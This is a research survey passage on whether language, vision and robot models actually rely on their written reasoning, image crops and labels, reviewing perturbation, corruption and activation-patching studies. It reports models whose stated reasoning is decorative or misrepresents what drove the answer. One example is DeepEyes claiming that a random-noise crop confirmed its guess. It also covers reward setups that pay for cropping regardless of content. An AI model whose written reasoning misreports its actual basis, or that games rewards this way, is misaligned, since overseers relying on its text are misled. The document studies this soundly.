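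Paul and colleagues' remedy, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the reasoning. They trained it with direct preference optimization, on examples from GPT-3, to prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that was irrelevant or led to a different answer. The second reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. They trained it on questions paired with good reasoning and the right answer, and on the same questions paired with altered reasoning and the wrong answer it implies. A model that answered from the question alone would get the altered examples wrong. Another term in the training loss is meant to make the right answer more probable after good reasoning than after altered reasoning, but the printed formula would do the reverse, probably because a minus sign is missing.

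In a version with 3 billion parameters, FRODO raised the indirect effect of altered reasoning on StrategyQA to 39.9 points, from 32.2 with ordinary training on written reasoning. Most of this gain came from the altered examples, since leaving them out reduced the effect to 34.6. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 65.1% to 82.1%. On QuaRel, another question set, the indirect effect rose only from 29.2 to 31.2. FRODO strengthens the influence of the reasoning but leaves a direct path from the question to the answer, because the answering model still sees the question.

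### The contribution of single steps

Newer models often write far more than four sentences, and swapping the whole text cannot show which sentences affected the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately. They stop the reasoning right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it gave after its full reasoning. They then change the numbers in that step by up to 3 and measure the confidence again. They make this comparison once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two differences in confidence, ignoring their direction.

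Changing the earlier steps as well helps to reveal steps that serve as backups. Suppose a model calculates a length of 12 cm and then checks it by another method. With the calculation intact, corrupting the check lowers the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.94, so the check looks useless. With the calculation corrupted, its confidence is 0.60 after a sound check and 0.20 after a corrupted one. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205. Changing only the check would have found only the 0.01 drop, just as deleting one damning phrase from the film review missed that phrase's effect.

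Even with this allowance, many steps had almost no effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps *decorative*, and some of them were checks. For example, a smaller Nemotron model simplified an expression to cot *x* and then verified the result, but corrupting the verification had practically no effect on the model's confidence.

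The score probably underrates early steps. If a step defines a variable that twenty later lines use, the model still can't give the final answer right after writing it. Its confidence will be low whether the definition is right or wrong, so the step will look decorative. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps scored higher on average.

They also removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer again, which largely preserved accuracy. But the remaining steps could still contain results that the model had worked out in the deleted ones. The model did not need to reread those steps, though it may have needed them in order to write what followed. A training experiment gives better evidence that some were unnecessary from the start. After training on 300 shortened examples, Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH while its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to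 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a third. The shorter reasoning is about 67% as long as the original.)

### Where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) returned to cutting the text after each sentence, but measured the model's confidence as well as its answer. Confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. For the open model gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, the boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's reasoning, depending on the task, and 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's. Both models kept writing after the boundary, often adding doubts and further checks, but their confidence in the final answer stayed high.

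Scalena and colleagues calculated these figures only from problems where reasoning helped, excluding cases in which the model was already right without reasoning or in which reasoning added less than 0.5 to its confidence in the correct answer. At least some of the visible revision was real, because gpt-oss-20b sometimes reached a different answer with high confidence before the boundary and later abandoned it. Reasoning with such a change of answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for reasoning without one.

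They then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the boundary left the final answer the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers instead, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

This comparison is slightly uneven because the model could still read the intact earlier text when the researchers corrupted the text after the boundary, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they deleted everything after it. The later text can also affect the answer, since corrupting half its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have no effect on the answer. "Unnecessary" would be more accurate, since the model reaches the same answer without them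 but can still follow errors in them. The researchers warn that these steps may have other uses, such as supporting a later turn in the conversation.

An experiment with smaller models found a case where damaging the reasoning seemed to help. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and measured the right answer's lead over its closest rival. They measured this lead in *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and divided it by the typical spread of the model's scores. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay or NLDD, is the percentage by which the lead shrinks:

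NLDD = 100 × (lead with clean reasoning − lead with corrupted reasoning) / |lead with clean reasoning|

If the lead falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 8 to 12, NLDD is −50.

On GSM8K, NLDD was about 96 for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. The models differed more on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, where NLDD was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and 20.6 for Llama. Gemma solved 99% of the puzzles, but its NLDD was −52.5, meaning that the corrupted reasoning made it more confident in the right answer on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed the answer and that its written reasoning interfered.

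Another possible explanation is that Gemma did better with less text, since the experiment shortens the reasoning as well as corrupting it. The error may also have accidentally pushed Gemma towards the right answer. One edit changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", which could make "False" more likely, and "False" is the correct answer to some of the puzzles. In those cases, a negative NLDD could mean that Gemma was following the corrupted text. An edit that would lead to a particular wrong answer if Gemma followed it, like the edits to the checklists, would distinguish between these explanations.

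Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the text, after which further steps contribute little. But in their detailed results on PrOntoQA, the most influential step for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder was the last of 16, so no later steps could be redundant. The position of Scalena and colleagues' boundary also varied widely between models, so a developer could not safely discard the last part of every chain of thought.

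### Whether the words matter or only the extra computation

Longer text lets a model do more computation, so reasoning might improve answers even if the model didn't use its content. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

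They also tested whether the wording contained a code, as with the refund agent that reads only the first word of its label. A second model, which could not see the question, paraphrased the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the assistant continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost every task. The improvement therefore seems to come from the text's meaning, at least in models not trained to hide information in it.

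Replacing the reasoning with dots, however, also removes the outline of the steps, which a model might need to organize its computation. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, kept the outline and hid only the results. They had GPT-4 decode words in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts when it answered immediately, but averaged 32% accuracy when it decoded one letter per line.

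The researchers then told GPT-4 to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy fell to about the level without reasoning, and it stayed there when they told GPT-4 to think of the correct letter before writing the asterisk. The extra lines helped only when GPT-4 wrote the letters in them. Prabhakar and colleagues add that models can be trained to reason internally, as Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024, so the result applies to models without such training.

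GPT-4 needed the written letters but did not always follow them. Prabhakar and colleagues tested 100 common words with a shift of 13, a code that internet forums often use to hide spoilers. In 55 cases GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter but still gave the right word. With a shift of 4, which is rarer online, this happened 34 times. For improbable letter strings, the figures were 19 and 1 respectively. GPT-4 seems to have combined the written letters with how likely different words were, so after writing S, T, A and Z it might answer "STAY". With the shift of 13, it may also have memorized how to get directly from the coded word to the answer.

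This helps when a step is wrong and the answer is an ordinary word, but it hurts when the steps are right and the answer is unusual. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter of 21 improbable strings correctly but gave the wrong final answer for 14.

### What an unchanged answer can show

An unchanged answer is especially hard to interpret when the model can keep writing after the edit. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh reversed the logic of a GPT-4o agent's first reasoning step. The answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. Only 30 traces were audited, out of a stated 500 questions.

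Khanzadeh interprets the unchanged answers as proof that the reasoning was "theater", but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. Suppose the edited first step denies that humans cause global warming. If the agent then writes that the evidence shows otherwise and answers accordingly, its answer may depend entirely on that new sentence. The experiment shows that the edit did not last, but it does not show that the written reasoning had no effect.

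Cutting the written reasoning short and forcing an immediate answer prevents the model from writing a correction. But the model can still recompute a missing result inside the network, from the question or from other steps. An unchanged answer shows only that the model could reach it without the deleted text, as with the refund agent that had a backup route.

Researchers can make such a finding more informative by ruling out other ways the model could reach its answer. Scalena and colleagues use only problems that the model fails without reasoning, which makes it less likely that the model can recompute everything from the question. Zhao and colleagues corrupt the earlier steps, where the same result may already appear. Measuring the model's confidence also helps, because an edit can lower it without changing the answer. If the model cannot write any more, has no other copy of the result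 and cannot solve the problem from the question alone, yet the edit doesn't change its confidence, it is probably not using the step at that point.

A changed answer is also ambiguous when researchers count any change, because corrupted text may just confuse the model. In the question about televisions, the answer should become 6% if 24% is changed to 20%. If 6% had been among the options and the assistant had chosen it, that would have been good evidence that the answer followed the content of the edited step. The assistant chose 4.67%, which shows only that the edit had an effect.

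## Boxes, image crops and subtasks named before an answer or an action

In some systems, when a model writes the coordinates of a box around part of an image, software crops that region, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. The model then has both a label, made up of the coordinates and anything it wrote about them, and a close-up of what the label refers to. Researchers can swap in a different close-up without changing the label. The experiments with checklists and written reasoning instead changed the label and kept the input the same.

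Suppose a user asks what a glove in a large photograph is made of. The model writes that it will look at the glove more closely, gives coordinates and receives a crop of that area. It can then zoom in somewhere else or answer. The whole photograph stays in its input, so it may answer from that without using the crop.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models that work like this: DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Thyme, which crops images by writing Python code. In their causal graph, the photograph and the question can affect the answer directly, through what the crop shows, or through the request for a crop alone, whatever the crop shows. To separate these routes, the researchers intervened on the whole tool, on all the crops in a run, and on one crop at a time.

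### Replacing every crop with a random one

They first ran each model with and without its zoom tool, changing only the instructions. Then they let the model use the tool but returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the photograph. They did this while the model was running, because replaying its original text would have leaked what the real crops had shown. The table gives accuracy on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details:

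| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random-crop runs that reached the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Replacing DeepEyes's crops with random ones raised its accuracy by 0.5 points, or one question. DeepEyes zoomed in about once per question, so the random crops had many chances to mislead it. Thyme's similar result is much weaker evidence, because Thyme made only 0.1 tool calls per question and the researchers rarely had a crop to replace.

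In one run, DeepEyes wrote that the glove was probably rubber and that it would zoom in to confirm this. The researchers returned an image of random colored pixels instead of the close-up. DeepEyes wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material that matched rubber, described its smooth texture, and answered "rubber". Someone reading only the text would think that the close-up had settled the question. The answer may still have relied on the glove, since DeepEyes could see it in the full photograph, but it did not rely on a close-up.

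Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points. In the same example, it wrote that its box seemed to have missed the glove and tried another box. Each new attempt also returned a random crop, so its average number of calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1. The limit was 12 calls, and a run that reached it without an answer counted as wrong.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment but made each model answer when it reached the limit, to see how much of the fall came from these unfinished runs. Accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3, still 51.2 points below its result with real crops. They conclude that Mini-o3 had lost useful visual evidence, but say that other reactions to the wrong crops may have contributed.

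Those other reactions probably matter more. Mini-o3 answered 82.3% of the questions correctly from the photograph alone, so real crops added only 5.5 points. If random crops had only removed the evidence in the real crops, its accuracy should have stayed near 82%. Instead, a series of wrong crops seems to have confused it or drawn it away from the photograph. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better with plain black crops (61.8%) than with random ones. In one run, its output included an apology for a technical problem, and it went back to the original image.

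The fall therefore shows that crops affect what Mini-o3 does, but greatly overstates how much its usual answers owe to them.

### Visual Evidence Gain

To find what a single crop contributes, Wang and colleagues stop a run at one request and check which answer the model favors. They add the marker that normally opens an answer, read the probabilities of the options, and subtract the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the right one. This lead, *g*, runs from −1 to 1. They measure it three times:

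1. *g*(before), just before the model requests the crop.
2. *g*(real), after the request and the real crop.
3. *g*(random), after the same request and a random crop, averaged over three random crops.

The change from *g*(before) to *g*(real) mixes the effect of the crop's content with the effect of having asked for it. The change from *g*(before) to *g*(random) contains the effect of asking, but not the content of the region the model chose. Subtracting one from the other gives the *Visual Evidence Gain*:

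[*g*(real) − *g*(before)] − [*g*(random) − *g*(before)] = *g*(real) − *g*(random)

For example, suppose the right option leads by 0.20 before the request, by 0.75 after the real crop and by 0.45 after a random one. The real crop adds 0.55 to the lead, but a random crop also adds 0.25, so the Visual Evidence Gain is the remaining 0.30.

An irrelevant crop can make a model more confident in the right answer. The researchers suggest that one reason is that asking to zoom in can strengthen the guess the model already had. DeepEyes, for example, had written "rubber" before it zoomed in. If a model's guesses are usually right, strengthening them will usually make it more confident in the right answer. The format may also contribute, because in training these models often answer after a crop has arrived. When the researchers force an answer before the request, the model may be less certain simply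 because it is answering at an unusual point.

These are the average results on V\* for the three models they analyzed in most detail. The third column can differ slightly from the difference between the first two because of rounding:

| Model | Rise in lead, real crop | Rise in lead, random crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with *g*(before) above 0.95 | Gain on the other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
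| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 37% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 64% | 0.55 |

DeepEyes became much more confident after zooming in, but 87% of the increase also occurred with a random crop. Comparing its confidence only before and after the zoom would therefore overestimate the value of the crop's content almost eightfold. For Qwen3-VL-8B, almost all of the increase came from the crop's content. A single random crop barely changed its lead, which supports the idea that the long series of further requests caused its collapse in the earlier experiment.

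The measure can overstate how much a crop helps. If a random crop misleads the model, *g*(random) falls and the real crop scores higher by comparison, even if it added nothing to what the model could already see in the photograph. The measure also covers only the model's immediate preference, before the model writes any more reasoning. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, so Wang and colleagues could not apply it to commercial systems such as OpenAI's o3.

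### When the model is already confident

If the right option already leads by 0.97, even a perfect close-up can raise that lead by at most 0.03. Wang and colleagues call a request *saturated* when the lead before the request is above 0.95. Nearly two thirds of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests were saturated, and their average Visual Evidence Gain was about zero. The average for its other requests was 0.55, so the near-zero average for saturated requests doesn't show that the model ignores images.

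Even if a saturated request is unnecessary, the model's answer may still depend on the crop it gets back. Similarly, a person who is almost sure that a door is locked may still check it, and would act differently if it opened. To test this in a confident model, a researcher would have to return a crop that contradicts its answer, such as an edited close-up that shows a rubber glove as knitted. A random patch of wall would not test this, because it gives the model no reason to change its answer.

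The researchers used these measurements to sort whole runs into four groups. Some runs contain no request. In *Calling Without Looking*, the model was saturated before its first request, or no crop beat a random one by at least 0.01. In *Looking Without Planning*, at least one crop helped, but the model continued to zoom in after it was already confident or used up its calls. The remaining runs are *Calibrated*, meaning that the model used the evidence well and stopped in time. The table shows the Calibrated share on V\* for the four models they could sort, and how much those runs contributed to the accuracy gained by using the tool:

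| Model | Calibrated runs | Total gain, in points | Gain from Calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 7.9% | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9% | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.1% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 45.0% | 5.5 | 3.3 |

For each of the three models that improved, most of the gain came from Calibrated runs. (For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain from these runs exceeded the total gain because the other groups lost accuracy overall.) Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool-use, since a higher score makes it look as if the model benefits from its crops in general.

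Some of this concentration follows from how they defined the groups. They measure the lead relative to the right answer, so a Calibrated run is by definition one in which a crop moved the model towards that answer. A model that was saturated before its first request already favored the right answer and would probably have given it without the tool, so it is not surprising that such runs gain little. The sizes of the groups are more informative, and so is how often the model had already written its final answer before it asked for a crop, a measure that does not use the lead. This happened in about 58% of the Calling Without Looking runs, compared with about 28% of the Calibrated runs.

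### Wrong crops and wrong sentences

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, compared the influence of crops with that of the surrounding text in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. In one condition, they kept the written reasoning but moved and resized each box so that the new crop barely overlapped the original. In the other, they kept the crops but had GPT-4o insert a single mistake into the reasoning to support one of the wrong options.

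On V\*, wrong crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.05 points and wrong text lowered it by 13.09. For Pixel Reasoner, the drops were 1.64 and 8.20. Neither drop from wrong crops was statistically significant. The pattern was the same on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large images, where wrong crops never changed either model's average accuracy by as much as one point. The DeepEyes results agree well with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that accuracy rose by one question.

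However, the false sentence is a stronger edit than the misplaced crop, because it names a wrong answer, while the crop only fails to show the right one. If the text says that the glove is leather and the crop shows a patch of floor, only the text gives the model a reason to answer "leather". The researchers also tried random noise and masking the object inside the crop, with similarly small effects on these two models. These edits also remove evidence instead of contradicting the answer, and the object remains visible in the full photograph. A fair comparison would need a convincing crop of a leather glove.

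The choice of models also matters. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner are among the models that random crops hardly affected in the other study, so one could not have predicted from these results what happened to Mini-o3 or Qwen3-VL.

Liu and colleagues blame the way developers train such models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each question, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards more likely. The rewards for these models depend on whether the final answer is right, whether the output has the right format, and whether it includes crops, but not on what the crops show. A model can therefore earn the full reward by cropping any region and answering correctly from its text. The incentive to do this is especially strong early in training, when the model still chooses regions badly, and it may then never learn to use the crops.

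Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation. If a model gets the right answer, it receives the same reward whether it used the close-up or ignored it. They present this as a hypothesis because testing it would require training several models that differ only in their reward.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they trained the same starting model with different rewards and measured how often its crops on V\* were *sufficient*, meaning that GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone. With a reward only for right answers and correct format, 28.8% were sufficient. With the reward used for Pixel Reasoner, which also encourages the model to crop, 7.9% were. Rewarding crops regardless of their content made them worse. This supports the account of why models choose bad regions, but it doesn't directly show that the reward made their answers independent of the crops.

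### Training for sufficient and small crops

Their remedy is to pay for crops that contain the evidence. During training, they send only the crops and the question to a separate, larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If it answers correctly, the sufficiency score *s* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A second score, *m*, favors small crops. It is the average amount of image data that the model's attempts at the question added through cropping, divided by the amount in this attempt, with a maximum of 2. The total reward is

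right answer + correct format + 0.5 × *s* × *m*

An attempt with a sufficient crop of average size earns a bonus of 0.5. If the crop is half the average size, the bonus doubles to 1. If the other model can't answer from the crop, there is no bonus, however small the crop is.

The size term was essential. When the researchers left it out, the model learned to "crop" the entire photograph, usually twice. A crop that large always contains the evidence but doesn't show where the model found it.

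With both terms, 75.9% of the model's crops on V\* were sufficient, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner and 59.4% for DeepEyes. Accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 85.9% and 89.0%. The training also made the answers depend more on the crops. Misplacing them now lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, which is statistically significant but amounts to only about seven of the 191 questions, and the average effect on HR-Bench was not significant. The model also became more sensitive to text. The effect of a false sentence rose from 8.20 points for Pixel Reasoner to 17.80, which is still almost five times the effect of misplacing the crops.

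This is understandable, because the reward checks whether *another* model can answer from the crop. The trained model can get the whole bonus by finding the right region and then answering from the full photograph. The sufficiency score measures whether the label points to good evidence, which helps a person check the answer, but it does not measure whether the model relied on that evidence. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship, across models and tasks, between accuracy and how relevant or sufficient the crops were.

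### Coordinates in text and regions marked on the image

Many systems write the box only as coordinates in the text and never return a crop. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much such coordinates contribute. Their dataset has about 12,000 brain scans on which doctors drew boxes around signs of dementia, described what each box shows and graded it. They trained a medical model, ExGra-Med, to write the coordinates, the description, the grade and finally a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia.

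When the model wrote everything itself, it diagnosed 60.4% of the test scans correctly. Its boxes matched the doctors' boxes poorly, with an average overlap score of about 25 out of 100. When the researchers supplied the doctors' coordinates as text, accuracy rose only to about 62%. It was 73% in a version where they marked the same regions on the scan itself. Le-Duc and colleagues report that with coordinates in text, the model often named parts of the brain but gave little attention to the numbers, which led to incomplete or invented descriptions.

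This is likely because the model has to convert written coordinates into a location on the scan before it can use them, while a drawn box already marks the location. A developer who wants a model to use a region may therefore get better results by drawing it on the image than by writing its coordinates.

The description had far more influence. When the researchers supplied the doctors' descriptions along with the boxes, accuracy reached 99%. The diagnosis therefore followed the description very closely, so a wrong description would probably have led to a wrong diagnosis even if the model had found the right region.

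Le-Duc and colleagues also changed the boxes during training. Giving each scan the boxes from a different scan lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 55.4%, and leaving the boxes out lowered it to 44.4%. Boxes from the wrong scans thus recovered 11 of the 16 points lost without boxes, so most of the benefit did not depend on the boxes being right, although the researchers take these results as evidence that accurate boxes are critical. Perhaps writing any box first helped in some other way, or the difference is partly chance, since the test scans come from only nine patients. In either case, a developer who saw only the drop from 60.4% to 44.4% could easily conclude that the model was using the location of each lesion.

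### Robots that name objects and subtasks

The same problem arises with robot *policies*, the models that choose a robot's movements. Zawalski and colleagues trained a policy to write out its plan and the positions of objects before moving a robot arm. They expected that having to predict these positions would "force the model to pay close attention" to the image. Training on this text raised the success rate by 28 percentage points over the same kind of policy without it. The policy also had to generate 350 tokens of text and action code per step instead of 7, which makes the robot slow.

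Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three possible explanations for the improvement by training a separate version of the policy for each. Learning to write the labels might give the network better internal representations of the scene, even if it never writes them again. Having labels in view during training might make the actions easier to learn. The extra tokens might simply allow more computation before each movement.

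In *reasoning dropout*, they left the labels out of a random part of the training examples, so that the policy learned to act both with and without them. They could then turn the labels off at run time. In *reasoning pre-training*, the network first learned only to write labels and then only to act. The table gives success rates for these policies, for one that used labels throughout and for a standard policy that never saw them. The simulated results come from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household tasks, and two harder versions of it. The others come from a real robot arm:

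| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Pre-training on labels, none at run time | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Dropout in training, no labels at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Labels in training and at run time | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, labels improved the success rate by 9.2 points, and the dropout policy kept 9.0 of those points without writing any labels. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks are so uniform that the network can memorize the labels' content. When they replaced the labels with meaningless "thinking tokens", success fell to about 64%, below the standard policy's rate, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. This is consistent with the earlier finding that rows of dots did not help a language model.

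Learning to write the labels mattered more than seeing them. When the policy saw labels during training but did not have to predict them, it succeeded 70.3% of the time in simulation. When it practiced labels and actions as separate tasks in the same training run, it succeeded 69.3% of the time, little better than with no labels. Dropout, which trains the network both to write the label and to choose an action with that label in its input, worked best.

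On the real robot, writing the labels at run time did seem to help. The full policy beat the dropout policy by 17.1 points. Without labels, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, mistakes that a box or a stated direction of movement should prevent. For example, the full policy put a screw in a bowl in 66.7% of attempts and the dropout policy in 16.7%. The full policy beat the pre-trained policy by only 8.1 points. With 111 trials per policy, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance could explain it.

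These results show why higher accuracy after training on labels is not evidence that a model uses its labels at run time. The usual comparison is between a model that trained with labels and writes them, and a model that did neither. In simulation, the first model scores 9.2 points higher, but turning off its labels lowers its score by only 0.2 points. On the real robot, it scores 27 points higher, and 8 to 17 of those points disappear without the labels, depending on which label-free policy is used for comparison. Training on the doctors' annotations also raised ExGra-Med's accuracy, from 49.4% to 60.4%, but this alone doesn't show whether a diagnosis depends on the box the model has just written.

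Even the real-robot result doesn't establish that the arm follows the content of each label. Chen and colleagues show several examples in which the robot succeeded although its text contained wrong or invented details, so its movements cannot have depended on every detail. Zawalski and colleagues' operator trials remain better evidence on whether a robot follows what its text says.

### Labels that exist only in training

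*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) later took the idea of dropping the labels much further. It describes ERVLA, a policy trained with dropout on 978,743 recorded robot runs with automatically written labels. At run time, ERVLA moves without writing anything. It succeeded on 86.9% of tasks in LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and layout of the original simulation, and on 53.2% in VLABench, a harder benchmark.

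Besides speed, the project gives another reason for leaving the labels out, which is that an early mistake affects everything after it when each action depends on a long text the model has just written. If the robot wrongly writes that the cup is on the left, the subtask, the planned movement and the movement itself may all be wrong too. The tool that computed grades from checklists passed on mistakes in the same way.

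The researchers also tested which labels are worth having. They trained separate policies that each wrote one kind of label before acting, and compared them on VLABench with a policy that wrote none and succeeded 19.0% of the time:

| Label written before the action | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Plan | −0.8 |
| Subtask | −0.6 |
| Box around each object | −1.4 |
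| Direction of movement | +4.1 |
| Path of points through the image | +4.8 |
| All fields together | +8.2 |

Stated subtasks and boxes, the labels a person could check most easily, did not help by themselves. The labels closest to the movement did. The project found that automatically generated boxes jump around between nearly identical video frames, so the network learns inconsistent answers for the same scene. This may partly explain the poor result with boxes.

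*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* concludes that labels should mainly serve as a training signal. That may well be right for performance, but an operator has nothing to read or correct if the robot writes nothing before it moves. Dropout allows a developer to turn the text back on for the operator's benefit, but a policy that works equally well without its labels may not respond when someone changes them. One could test this by replacing "carrot" with "mushroom" in the robot's text, moving the box to match, and seeing which object the arm picks up.

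## Activation patching of the stated steps

The experiments so far changed what a model reads, such as its checklist, its reasoning or an image crop. *Activation patching* instead changes the internal values the network computes from what it reads. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of these values from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. This can show where in the network the content of a stated step affects the answer, if it does.

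The network processes text in layers. Every token has a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to these numbers. Through attention, a layer can also bring in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens at that layer. To make a patch, researchers therefore choose which token's numbers to replace and at which layer.

### Patching a two-hop lookup

Suppose that a prompt contains these facts about invented people:

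- The teacher of Tavo is Mirp.
- The neighbor of Mirp is Lund.
- The neighbor of Dosk is Pell.

The question is who the neighbor of Tavo's teacher is, and the model has to write down each step. Patching the first step takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model writes "Step 1: Mirp", "Step 2: Lund" and "Answer: Lund".
2. **Counterfactual run.** The researchers change the first fact so that Tavo's teacher is Dosk. The model writes "Step 1: Dosk", "Step 2: Pell" and "Answer: Pell". The researchers save the residual stream at "Dosk" in step 1.
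3. **Patched run.** They return to the original prompt and the original first step. At one layer, say the eighth, they overwrite the numbers at "Mirp" with the saved numbers from "Dosk". The text still says "Mirp", and the model writes the rest itself.

If the answer is still Lund, the patch had no visible effect. If it is some third name, the patch *disrupted* the answer, perhaps only by impairing the network's computation in general. If it is Pell, the answer *flipped to the target*. A flip is much better evidence than a disruption, because the researchers predicted Pell in advance and general impairment would be unlikely to produce it.

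### Results for two Qwen models

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this experiment on 250 lookups with two to six steps. The names were made-up words, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. They kept only the runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format, and patched every step in turn. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, that left 224 lookups and 851 patches. The results were:

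| What the researchers changed | Answers that flipped to the target |
|---|---|
| Internal values at the stated step (layer 8) | 76.9% |
| Internal values at a random position (same saved values) | 11.3% |
| Internal values at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The text of the stated step | 88.2% |

Two other controls gave the expected results. Patches made after the model had written its answer never changed the answer. When the researchers copied in a name from an unrelated problem, the model gave that name as its answer in 1% to 15% of cases.

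Putting the new name's values at a random position sometimes flipped the answer too, so a few of the flips at the stated step may have happened the same way. The test also covers the last step of each lookup, which already states the answer, so a flip there shows only that the model copies its last line. If every lookup had been usable, last steps would make up a quarter of all steps tested and half of those in two-step lookups. Even so, most of Qwen3-4B's stated steps clearly carried content that its answers depended on.

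Qwen3-1.7B did worse, reaching 54.8% at its best middle layer. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step lookups to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get harder.

Mistakes in later steps could produce the same decline. After a patch to the first of six steps, the model must still make five correct lookups to reach the target. If it got each one right 80% of the time, it would reach the target in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases, even if every step depended entirely on the one before. The smaller model's rate for edited text also fell, to no more than about 49% on the longest lookups, which fits this explanation. Counting how often the *next* step followed the patch would distinguish later mistakes from weaker dependence between steps.

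### Do text edits overstate the dependence?

For 111 steps in Qwen3-4B, editing the text flipped the answer but patching the internal values did not. The reverse held for 14 steps. The difference is 97 of 851 steps, or 11.4 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how faithful the reasoning is, and that developers should treat scores from such edits as upper bounds. They suggest that after an edit, the model may just be rereading a transcript that no longer makes sense.

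But in ordinary generation, too, a label affects the answer because the model rereads the transcript. So if the answer follows the edited step, it depends on that step.

The patch may instead be the incomplete test. A patch at layer 8 replaces "Mirp" only for the later layers, so the tokens that follow can still take information from the original "Mirp" in the layers up to that point, and they may use it. A text edit removes the word from every layer. The patch also covers only part of a name when the two names have different numbers of tokens.

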